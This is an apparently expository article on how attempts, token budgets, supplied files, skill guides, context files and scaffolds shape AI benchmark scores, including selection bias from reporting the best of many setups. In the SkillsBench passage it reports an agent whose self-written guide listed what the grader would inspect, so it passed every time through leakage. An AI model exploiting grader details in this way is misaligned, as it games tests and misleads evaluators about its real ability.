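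Newer models generally gained less from separate runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, although with only twelve problems, each solution changes the score by more than eight percentage points.

The any-of-10 scores also assume that somebody can recognise the successful run. Outside a test, separate runs may not be possible, because an agent can't take back an e-mail it has sent. Yang and colleagues therefore had agents draft several plans and carry out only one. Averaged over the models, this did not improve results on either kind of agent task, partly because some models often failed to produce a usable plan or choice.

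### When to start over

When software can score every submission, the best approach may be somewhere between one long run and many short ones. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four AI agents up to 100 million tokens per run on 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program faster. They measured progress in Elo points, using independent attempts as the baseline.

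If one group contains n attempts and another contains m, all of equal quality, the best attempt overall is in the first group with probability n/(n + m), or odds of n to m. Ten-to-one odds correspond to 400 Elo points, so making ten times as many attempts always adds 400 points. Continuing a long run is a better use of tokens than starting new attempts only while the run gains more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in budget.

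Several agents beat this rate early in a run, but in the combined results all four were below it at the largest budgets. On a puzzle about packing shapes, the agent Kimi Code fell below the rate at 38 million tokens. A total of 100 million tokens is enough for about 2.6 runs of that length, which suggested using three. Three runs finished 264 points ahead of one long run and 355 ahead of ten short ones, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. However, finding the right length first required long runs on the same puzzle, because the average over similar problems gave a different length.

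Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and then only refines it. A new run gives it a chance to choose a better one. Unlike agents, whose progress slowed, leading human contestants made larger gains late in programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days than they did early on.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for comparing the two options. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N runs scores about μ + σ√(2 ln N) when N is large. For a fixed total running time, longer runs raise μ but lower N. On one machine-learning task, doubling the length of a run from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. With a standard deviation of 11.8, the expected best score is about 70 for ten 6-hour runs and 66 for five 12-hour runs.

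Runs can also share what they learn. Wang and colleagues gave a team of ten agents a forum where they could post results and read one another's notes. On the same task, a team scored 79.0 on average, compared with 69.1 for the best of ten agents working separately. With 100 agents, ten teams of ten beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tried both.

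## What reference files and instructions add

A model with more attempts or a larger token budget still works from the same material. Changing the material can make a much bigger difference, or almost none. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) is a benchmark of questions about US government finances from the software company Databricks. GPT-5.4 answered fewer than 1% of them from memory, but 57% when it was given the pages with the relevant figures and could also search the web. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents written guides to the kind of work they were doing, and the average score rose from 76.6% to 76.9%.

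### Facts, shortcuts, requirements and solutions

Reference files and instructions can supply facts that the model lacks, save it from searching, specify what the grader wants, or give away part of the solution. The table shows an example of each from the property manager's rent task.

| Effect of the material | Example | Would the manager have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies facts | The ledger of payments | Yes, and nobody could do the task without it |
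| Saves searching | A note that the late-fee clause is on page 31 of the lease | Only if someone has already looked it up |
| Specifies what the grader wants | A list of the columns that the grader will check | Partly: managers know their own preferences, but not a benchmark's criteria |
| Gives away part of the solution | A spreadsheet with a working late-fee formula | Sometimes, from an earlier month |

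One file often has several of these effects. Last month's spreadsheet, for example, shows the layout the manager expects and contains the formula. If the manager has that file, it makes sense to attach it, so a test that includes it is realistic. But the test then measures how well the model updates a spreadsheet, which is easier than designing one.

Choosing the files for a model also helps it. Supplying a ledger and a lease signals that both matter, while in an office the same two documents may sit on a shared drive among thousands of others. *OfficeQA Pro*, a paper by Databricks researchers, criticizes GDPval for leaving the search for files out of its tasks.

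### Benchmarks with several levels of help

Some benchmarks set the same task with different amounts of material. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether an agent can reproduce published results by running the researchers' code. At the hardest of its three levels, the agent gets the code with a general description and has to install the right software. At the middle level, it also gets instructions for setting up a prepared environment that can run the code. At the easiest level, it gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the requested figures in it.

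Someone checking whether a paper's results are reproducible has the code but not the output of a successful run. Performance at the easiest level is therefore a poor measure of how useful the agent would be to that person. It still helps with diagnosis, because an agent that does well at the easiest level and badly at the hardest can read results but can't get the code to run.

In CyberGym, the agent must write an input that triggers a known flaw in a program. At the lowest of four levels, it receives only the program's code. The higher levels add a description of the flaw, then a record of the crash it causes, and finally the repaired code, which largely reveals where the flaw is. How realistic these additions are depends on the user, since a researcher looking for unknown flaws has only the code, while an attacker whose targets haven't installed a published update may also have the repair.

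### The same questions with and without documents

The 133 questions in OfficeQA Pro draw on the Treasury Bulletins, a series of statistical reports that began in 1939 and now runs to 89,000 pages. Answers have to match exactly, and one question requires finding the straight line that best fits income tax receipts from 1929 to 1942.

Databricks tested three models in two ways. In a single call, the model received the question, sometimes with pages attached, and wrote one answer. As an agent, it could search files, run programs and use the web. The "needed pages" contain the figures needed to answer the question. "Parsed" means Databricks' own software had first converted the PDFs into structured text.

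| Condition | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, question only | under 1% | under 3% | under 3% |
| Single call, needed pages and web search | 57.1% | 36.1% | 52.6% |
| Agent, full collection | 36.1% | 48.1% | 18.1% |
| Agent, full collection, parsed | 56.4% | 54.1% | 29.3% |
| Agent, needed pages | 54.9% | 60.9% | 39.1% |
| Agent, needed pages, parsed | 65.4% | 66.9% | 46.6% |

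The first two rows show a very large effect, but the choice of questions exaggerates it. The researchers removed every question that earlier models could answer from memory, which pushed the question-only scores towards zero. They also removed questions that two strong agents both answered correctly with the parsed documents, which lowered the scores with files.

Models need much less help on questions about ordinary professional knowledge. *ORQA* (2026) has 480 six-option multiple-choice questions about various occupations. Claude Opus 4.6 got 62.4% of them right without any material, and web search greatly improved the models' scores.

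The grader's strictness matters too. If OfficeQA Pro had accepted answers within 5% of the right figure, the models would have scored between 17% and 24% when given only the question. They often had a rough idea of the figure and needed the document to get it exactly right.

The Bulletins are also available online, so a model could in principle find the facts itself. In a single call with web search but without being given the pages, GPT-5.4 reached only 11.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to give a final answer about 80% of the time because it reached its limit of 50,000 output tokens. It might have found more with a higher limit.

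Giving the agents only the needed pages instead of the full collection raised their scores by 13 to 21 points. The facts were available in both conditions, so the gain came from not having to search and from having fewer similar figures to confuse with the right ones. Claude Opus 4.6's time per question also fell from 31 minutes to 7, and its cost from $4.55 to $1.19. Under a tight time limit, the difference in scores would probably be larger.

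Few users would have exactly these pages. The question writers knew which ones to supply because they had written the questions from them. A Treasury analyst with a new question would have the whole collection, so the full-collection scores are a better guide to the results that analyst would get.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger gap. Its 830 questions each combine several obscure clues, and the answers are in a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. GPT-4.1 answered 35.4% of the questions correctly with the better of two search engines, and 93.5% when it was given the documents containing the evidence.

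Questions have about six evidence documents on average, and some of these documents state the answer. Supplying them gives the model facts, removes the need to search and sometimes reveals the answer, so the 58-point gap combines all three effects. GPT-5, a stronger model, scored 70.1% when it had to search the collection with the same engine.

### Guides written by specialists

Developers often package expertise for agents as a "skill", a folder of written instructions that may also hold scripts, templates and worked examples. The agent can open the folder when needed. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, natural science and office work. Li, Liu and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold on every task, three times with the skills and three times without.

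The guides raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points, and the ranking of the models changed. In the OpenHands scaffold, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 45.7% of the tasks without guides and GLM 5.1 solved 32.7%. With guides, GLM 5.1 solved more, 58.4% compared with 54.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. A company that supplies its agents with good guides might therefore choose a different model from one that doesn't.

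A guide can give away a task's answer, so Li and colleagues tried to keep solutions out of the guides. Each guide had to cover a class of problems, and automated checks rejected guides that contained a task's file names, special numbers or expected output.

The researchers then studied the ten tasks that gained the most, by an average of 67 points. Some of the guides for these tasks included a script with suitable settings, which did part of the task. Others named the right source of data. Several stated the exact file format the automated grader would inspect, or a property it would test. Users may well have scripts and format rules from earlier projects, but they can't know the details of a hidden test, except where it checks something they would have asked for anyway.

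These ten tasks account for nearly half of the overall gain. On the other 77, the average gain was about 10 points. The researchers also rejected candidate tasks on which the guides made no measurable difference. This is reasonable in a benchmark that compares how well agents use guides, but it means the 16.6-point gain is probably larger than a guide would bring on a typical task.

Three of the agents also wrote their own guides, which a fresh copy of the agent then used. Their scores fell 8 to 12 points below the scores without any guide. In many of the runs that the researchers examined, the second agent never opened the guide. In others the guide was wrong. One told the agent to treat the measurements of a scanned object as millimetres, so the calculated mass was off by a factor of 1,000. (The researchers later changed the grader to accept this interpretation.)

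The clearest success for a self-written guide was a case of leakage. The agent wrote the guide inside the environment used for grading and listed the parts of a web page that the grader would inspect. Claude Code passed every time with this guide and never with the specialists' general guide.

### Guides that made little difference

Han and colleagues took 98 public guides for software work and had a model write ten tasks for each, so every task was relevant to its guide. Four combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task once with the guide and once without, giving 3,920 pairs of attempts. The results were identical in 69% of the pairs.

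The researchers found no statistically significant effect for 92 of the 98 guides. Four guides helped and two did harm. Even if all 98 had no effect, a test at the usual 5% threshold would have flagged about five by chance, so some of these six results may be flukes. The largest gain, 17.7 points, is more convincing because it appeared in all four combinations and has a clear cause. The tasks required a particular software library, and the guide included an instruction to use it. Without the guide, the agent never added the library in half of the runs and wrote its own replacement.

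The largest loss, 17.0 points, came with a guide that contained templates. Agents followed the templates even when they conflicted with the task instructions, for instance by putting required files in the wrong place.

One likely reason the guides in SkillsBench helped so much more is that Han and colleagues listed the acceptance criteria in every task. Agents without a guide already knew what the grader would check, so a guide could add little in that respect. Models also know common programming practice well, which may leave less for a guide to add. In SkillsBench itself, guides added 11.6 points in software engineering and 28.8 in natural science. The scores aren't directly comparable, because Han and colleagues measured the share of checks that an attempt passed, while Li and colleagues required it to pass all of them.

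Many software projects now include an instruction file for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md. It explains how the project is organised, which commands to run and which conventions to follow. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents with models from 2025 on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from less familiar ones.

Agent-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second. Files written by the projects' developers, available only for the second set, raised it by 2.4%. With one run per task, none of these changes was statistically significant. The agent-generated files increased costs by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

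The agents followed the instructions. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, but this extra work rarely turned a failure into a success. Overviews of a project's folders didn't help them reach the relevant code sooner.

The method may understate the value of the files. The researchers had a model rewrite the 138 task descriptions to specify the expected behaviour, which probably left less for the files to add. The grader checked only whether the program worked, but a developer who writes an AGENTS.md file may care just as much about naming rules or documentation. Gloaguen and colleagues still recommend such files for unusual conventions.

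*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on tasks from three projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of its runs without the file and 55.6% with it, while GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. In the narrowly failed attempts that Khatri examined, the usual cause was a design or coding mistake that no fact in the file would have prevented.

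This study is too small to settle the question. Khatri calculated that, with 17 tasks, it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. It does show how a file can help without changing the success rate. One project's file warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude ran the full set less often and finished about 23% sooner, though this is based on only five tasks.

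### Why more files may not help

An extra file helps only if the model finds the relevant passage, reads it correctly and combines it with the other information it has, and the model can fail at any of these steps.

Finding the documents was most of the difficulty in BrowseComp-Plus. With a simple keyword search, GPT-4.1 found 16% of the evidence documents and answered 15% of the questions. With a search engine that compares meanings, it found 37% and answered 35%. GPT-5 answered 56% of the questions with the keyword search and 70% with the better engine, which also required slightly fewer searches. A test with a large collection of files therefore measures the search engine along with the model.

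Software can avoid the search by putting all the files into the model's input, but long inputs can lower performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, programming and other questions. As the input grew, performance fell by 13.9% to 85%, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information and the input contained nothing distracting. The drop was similar when the evidence came immediately before the question. The researchers suggest having the model copy out the relevant evidence, then solve the problem from that shorter text.

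These models were from 2025, and newer ones may lose less. The result still matters for experiment design, because if a score falls after testers add irrelevant files, the cause may be the length of the input, the misleading content or both.

Misreading documents is a separate source of error. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) tests models with questions about office documents. On the questions that require knowledge of a field, the best of three models, GPT-5.5 Thinking, was 59.3% accurate. In OfficeQA Pro, models misread nested tables and old scans even when they had the right pages. GPT-5.4 did about 15% worse on documents from the 1930s to the 1970s than on later ones, which are mostly digital.

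The OfficeQA Pro table suggests that reading pages can matter as much as finding them. GPT-5.4 scored 56.4% when given the full collection as parsed text and 54.9% when given just the needed pages as PDFs. The other two models gained more from having the right pages than from having parsed text. Each question is worth 0.75 percentage points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.6% when it received the needed PDF pages directly in a single call, but 39.1% as an agent with the same pages. This may be because the agents used other programs to extract the text and never read the PDFs with the model's own vision. Claude Opus 4.6, however, did far better as an agent. How a scaffold presents a file can matter as much as whether the file is there.

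Even when a model has the right passages and reads them correctly, it still has to reconcile them. The Treasury often revised its statistics in later issues, so two Bulletins can give different figures for the same month. According to *LongHarness* (2026), a second version of OfficeQA Pro tests this more heavily. It has 90 questions and expands the collection from 697 documents to 1,435, and many answers require values from different series, versions or documents. An extra file can then lower a score by adding a figure that is out of date or uses another definition.

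Instructions can conflict in the same way. In SkillsBench, the agent scored lower with guides on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some guides led the agent to use a more complicated method than the task needed, and others led it to use a tool it couldn't get to work.

In SkillsBench, tasks with the longest guides gained 0.7 points, while tasks with shorter ones gained 14 to 21. This is weak evidence that short guides are better, because only five tasks had the longest guides, and they were different tasks from the rest. A fair test would try a short guide and a long one on the same task.

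### GDP.pdf and DAYJOB: Tax

Surge AI, a company that produces data for training and testing models, runs several benchmarks based on professional documents. In GDP.pdf, models answer questions about PDFs from experts' work, such as financial filings and dosage tables. On Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page, GPT-6.1 Sol has the highest score at 35%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 34.2%.

DAYJOB: Tax is much larger, with 50 tax assignments and 1,789 files, or about 36 files per assignment. Agents have to go through a client's records, notice issues the client may have overlooked and prepare the tax work. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra passes 4.8%, and three models pass none.

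Surge's results don't establish that models can't cope with so many files, because the company gives every model the same files and never tests an assignment with fewer. The scores could also reflect the difficulty of tax law, the issues hidden on purpose, and the strict grading, which requires an attempt to earn at least 95% on the grading criteria. The best models reach 42.5% and 48.3% in the company's finance and healthcare tests, but those tests differ from the tax test in much more than the number of files.

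Scores on GDP.pdf depend heavily on whether partly correct answers get credit. In June 2026, Reducto, which sells document-parsing software, reported results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On average, their answers met 75.6% of the criteria, but only 21.7% of answers met all of them.

Reducto then added its own parsed version of each document to the PDF. The share of answers that met every criterion rose from 21.7% to 30.7%, and the share of criteria met rose from 75.6% to 77.9%. The parsed text contained no new facts, so the gain, if it is real, comes from easier reading, despite the input being 82% longer. Scores rose most on engineering documents, with their wiring diagrams and parts tables, and fell slightly on documents about personnel and property.

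Reducto's result calls for caution because the company has an interest in it and describes the comparison inconsistently. In the text, Reducto says it ran both conditions and graded them identically, but in the captions it attributes the scores for PDFs alone to Surge's leaderboard. If the captions are right, the two conditions may have had different graders, which could account for some of the 9 points.

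OfficeQA Pro offers some support, since parsing raised its agents' scores by 6 to 20 points on the full collection. Databricks sells the parser, though, so this evidence isn't independent of commercial interests either. Its researchers also removed the machine-readable text from many of the PDFs, which made the unparsed files harder to read than the originals. In another experiment with the same three models, the average score was 50.4% with Databricks' parser and 38.4% with Docling, a free parser. A convincing test would come from someone with no commercial interest in the result, and would use one grader and repeated runs for both conditions.

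### An experiment to separate the effects

A cleaner experiment would give a model the same request under four conditions. In the rent task, these would be:

- no files;
- only the needed files, the ledger and the lease;
- the needed files in a folder with fifty others, such as leases for other buildings and last year's ledger;
- only the needed passages, meaning the late-fee clause and the relevant rows of the ledger.

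| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Needed files against no files | How much the information in the files adds |
| Needed files against the full folder | The cost of finding the right files and ignoring the others |
| Needed passages against needed files | The cost of finding the passage inside a file and handling a longer input |
| Failures with the passages alone | Errors in reading, reasoning or understanding the request |

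Testers would have to keep the wording of the request and the file format the same in every condition. To separate the effect of distraction from that of length, they could add a fifth condition that replaces the fifty distracting documents with meaningless text of equal length. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SkillsBench lacks such a control. The four conditions also don't show how much a file helps by revealing what the grader rewards or part of the solution. To measure that, testers would have to add the grading criteria or a worked example separately.

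The effect of files may also change with the number of attempts. Suppose a model finds the right file in the full folder in 40% of attempts and, when it has the file, answers correctly 80% of the time. Its single-attempt score is 32% with the full folder and 80% with only the needed file, a difference of 48 points. With four independent attempts, the any-of-4 scores are 79% and nearly 100%. The difference shrinks to 21 points because repeated attempts partly make up for the difficult search.

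If the model can't know the answer without the file, extra attempts increase the file's measured benefit. Without the file, the model scores zero even with four attempts. If the file gives it an even chance on each attempt, the benefit grows from 50 points with one attempt to 94 with four. An experiment that varies only the files or only the number of attempts would miss this interaction.

For a best-of-N score, the testers would also have to decide which files to give the judge that picks the best attempt. Without the ledger, a judge can compare the layout of four spreadsheets but can't check their totals against it. If the model and the judge both receive the ledger, some of the gain may come from better selection rather than better attempts.

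OfficeQA Pro comes close to covering the four conditions. It has results for no files, the needed pages and the full collection, but none for complete copies of only the needed Bulletins. The question-only test also used single calls, while the test with the full collection used agents. The researchers tried one to four runs per question with a majority vote and an oracle, but only on the full collection, so their results can't show whether extra runs help more or less when the model already has the right pages.

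Part of the question could be answered from existing SkillsBench data. Li and colleagues published the results of all three runs per task, with and without guides, and their main scores average the three. Anyone could use those results to calculate any-of-3 scores for both conditions and check whether the 16.6-point gain grows or shrinks.

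## How the choice of setup enters published scores

Changing only the scaffold can move a published score by more than the usual gap between two leading models. GPT-6 Astra had two scores on the same benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%, when OpenAI released it in September 2026.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with human players. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses.

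ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups, a standard harness and a provider adapter. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward during a game. The provider adapter uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, a step called compaction.

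| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

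Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter was cheaper at every setting. On the games it solved with both setups, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

About five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI explained the likely reason in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and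 the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra confirm that these settings matter a great deal.

Both of Astra's scores are valid. The standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapter measures how well Astra plays with the memory features that OpenAI's products use. ARC Prize now reports and labels both.

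A comparison is misleading when it mixes scores from different harnesses. In its launch table, OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and explained in a footnote that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. This reduces Astra's lead from 92 points to 55, which is still very large.

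Claude Opus 5's low score may also be largely due to the harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 completed every level with Strands' own harness. This is the developers' own result, and their harness may give a model more help than OpenAI's adapter does. Even so, Astra's 70-point lead over Opus 5 in the launch table is weak evidence of which model is better at these games.

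### What the release tables disclose

OpenAI notes under its tables for Astra that the scores "are the maximum at any effort", meaning that it reports the result from the best reasoning setting for each benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, the best setting was "high", which scored 99.9%, compared with 98.6% for "max". According to TNW, the draft announcement that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch listed 98.6%. OpenAI probably replaced the result at maximum effort with the best result at any effort.

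OpenAI gives the number of attempts for only one benchmark, SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. The table uses the single-attempt scores for both models, so the comparison is fair. Comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's single-attempt score would have widened the gap from 32 points to 43.

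The footnotes disclose several other differences in test conditions:

| Benchmark | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode | Astra received extra instructions on writing clean code, similar to those in OpenAI's coding product Codex | Part of Astra's score may come from the instructions |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Runs stopped after 300 turns | Sol scored 5.5%, but 11.5% when it reached the limits less often |
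| ExploitGym | OpenAI removed the six-hour limit for Astra and Sol | Little, according to OpenAI, because both models are fast |
| BenchCAD | The Claude scores come from a version of the test with three modifications | The models did not take exactly the same test |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 answered when Claude Fable 5.1 refused | Fable's score includes another model's answers |
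| ScreenSpot-Pro and ExploitGym | The scores listed for Claude Fable belong to Claude Mythos | Fable's users may get worse results |

The last two rows reflect how Anthropic sells its models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A tester measuring what the underlying model can do should use Mythos. Fable's results, including its refusals and any answers from a substitute model, are more relevant to most customers.

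Independent testers often include the test conditions in the name of the result. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the model as "Max, Default Fallback", meaning maximum effort with a substitute model available. With this setup, the model scored 65 on the company's Intelligence Index, at an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. A user who chooses a cheaper setting may not get the same performance.

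For coding, Artificial Analysis names the scaffold as well. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports Coding Agent Index scores of 59 for Google's model with Antigravity CLI at high effort and 62 for Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Code at maximum effort. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) likewise tested Astra in Codex and Anthropic's models in Claude Code. Results like these help a developer choose between products, but they can't show how much of a three-point difference comes from the model, because the scaffold and the effort setting differ too.

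Published scores can also change after a launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported in Fortune that OpenAI had altered several numbers since first posting the launch announcement. According to TNW, Astra's rate on a hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%, and Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78%, then settled at 83%.

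OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points, depending on the version of the model, the scaffold and the run. That could explain the FrontierMath changes, because the percentages in OpenAI's table suggest that the test had about 41 problems, so a ten-point change is only four problems. But readers still can't tell from this explanation which conditions changed. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI proposed that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published score.

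Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* mentions two earlier disputes of this kind, both from 2025. Critics accused xAI of publishing misleading charts for its model Grok 3, and Meta admitted that it had promoted scores from a version of a model that differed from the one it gave developers.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Researchers can measure a scaffold's effect by running the same model on the same tasks with different scaffolds. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard did this on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The team's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, was meant to work with any model. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* compares it with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold.

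| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |

Opus 4.1 was the best of the four models with CORE-Agent and the worst with Claude Code. The team was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

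Opus 4.5's score then rose from 78% to 95% without any change to the model or scaffold. The team found that the automated grader had wrongly rejected its answers on eight tasks, and removed a ninth task that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. Many of these grading errors had gone unnoticed while agents were too weak to reach the right answers. The 95% is a better estimate for Opus 4.5, but it isn't comparable with other models' scores unless someone checks those models' rejected answers just as carefully.

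Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more systematic comparison. GAIA is a benchmark of everyday research tasks that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Five models attempted 139 questions three times each with three scaffolds:

- a simple loop called ReAct, in which the model alternates between thinking and acting;
- a team of three roles, in which a planner divides up the task, an actor carries it out and a rater reviews the progress;
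- a planner that writes a complete plan without using any tools, followed by an executor that carries it out.

On the harder questions, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds was 28 points, excluding runs that a software defect interrupted. Most of those runs used the two scaffolds with planners. If they count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The defect did not affect Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5, which had gaps of 17 and 6 points.

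Some of the 28-point gap may come from differences in the scaffolds' tools rather than in how they organise the work. Opus did worst with ReAct, which had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor.

The smallest gap, GPT-5.5's six points, could be mostly chance. Starace measures the highest score minus the lowest, which will usually be above zero even if all three scaffolds are equally good. With 258 attempts per scaffold and an even chance of success on each, chance alone would produce an average gap of about five points.

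Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold, but Opus, the strongest Claude model in the study, gained the most from planning on the harder questions. He had also expected the planner with an executor to do better on tasks that involve reading files. It did not, possibly because this planner has no tools and must write the plan before anyone has opened the files.

A wider analysis by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues uses the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results for 18 models on several benchmarks. In the most extreme cases, one scaffold reached the same accuracy as another at about a hundredth of the cost. Switching to a specialised scaffold helped every model on ScienceAgentBench, but on GAIA it helped some models and harmed others. The ranking of models changed substantially between scaffolds on most of the benchmarks, though it stayed mostly the same on SciCode.

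Gundlach and colleagues also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost, which accounted for about half of the variation. Adding the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the model did.

This finding applies only to the models and scaffolds in the data. All 18 were leading models at release, so a sample with weaker models would probably give the model a larger share. Including a very poor scaffold would increase the scaffold's share. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that many of their results depend on the general-purpose scaffold they used as a baseline.

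They recommend that a leaderboard meant to predict ordinary performance use the scaffold that people will work with. To measure the most a model can do, they suggest running several scaffolds and taking the best result, which is reasonable but introduces a statistical bias.

### Why the best of many setups looks too good

Suppose testers try ten prompts on a benchmark of 200 tasks, and with every prompt the model has a 50% chance of solving each task. The prompts are equally good, but luck will spread their scores around 50%. The highest of the ten scores will average about 55%. If the testers report that score, they overstate the model's performance by about five points, even though every run was genuine.

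Unlike a selector in best-of-N sampling, the testers pick a whole setup after seeing its total score. Someone who uses the winning prompt on new tasks will get 50%, because the luck that made it win will not carry over.

The size of the bias depends on the number of tasks, n, and the number of setups, H. If each task has the same chance p of success, luck gives a score a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For equally good setups with independent results, the highest score exceeds the true one on average by about

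√(p(1 − p)/n) × m(H)

where m(H) is the expected highest value among H random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, give m(5) as 1.163 and m(10) as 1.539. As H grows, m(H) increases roughly like √(2 ln H), which is always slightly too high. For 100 setups, the approximation gives 3.03 and the exact value is 2.51.

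The table shows the bias in percentage points for p = 0.5.

| Setups tried (H) | 50 tasks | 200 tasks | 800 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 8.9 | 4.4 |

Most of the bias comes from the first few setups. Going from 10 to 100 setups increases it by only about 60%. Using four times as many tasks halves the bias.

The bias can make one of two equally good systems look better. If one company tries a single setup, another reports the best of ten, and all eleven setups are equally good, each is equally likely to score highest. The second company will therefore come out ahead about ten times in eleven, ignoring ties. A reader who sees only the two published scores cannot detect this.

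The table assumes the worst case, in which luck affects every task. Real benchmarks contain some tasks that a model almost always solves and others it never solves, and these add little noise. For the earlier example of 50 easy, 30 hard and 20 impossible tasks, the best of ten equal setups would score about 4.7 points too high, while the formula gives 7.7 when applied to the average success rate. The bias is also smaller if the setups tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks for reasons other than difficulty, as two nearly identical prompts might.

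OpenAI's "maximum at any effort" is a choice of this kind, although the effort levels do differ in quality. If a model had a 90% chance of solving each of 41 problems at all six effort levels, the highest of its six scores would average about 95%. There was little room for such an effect on ARC-AGI-3, where nearly all of Astra's scores with the adapter were above 98%.

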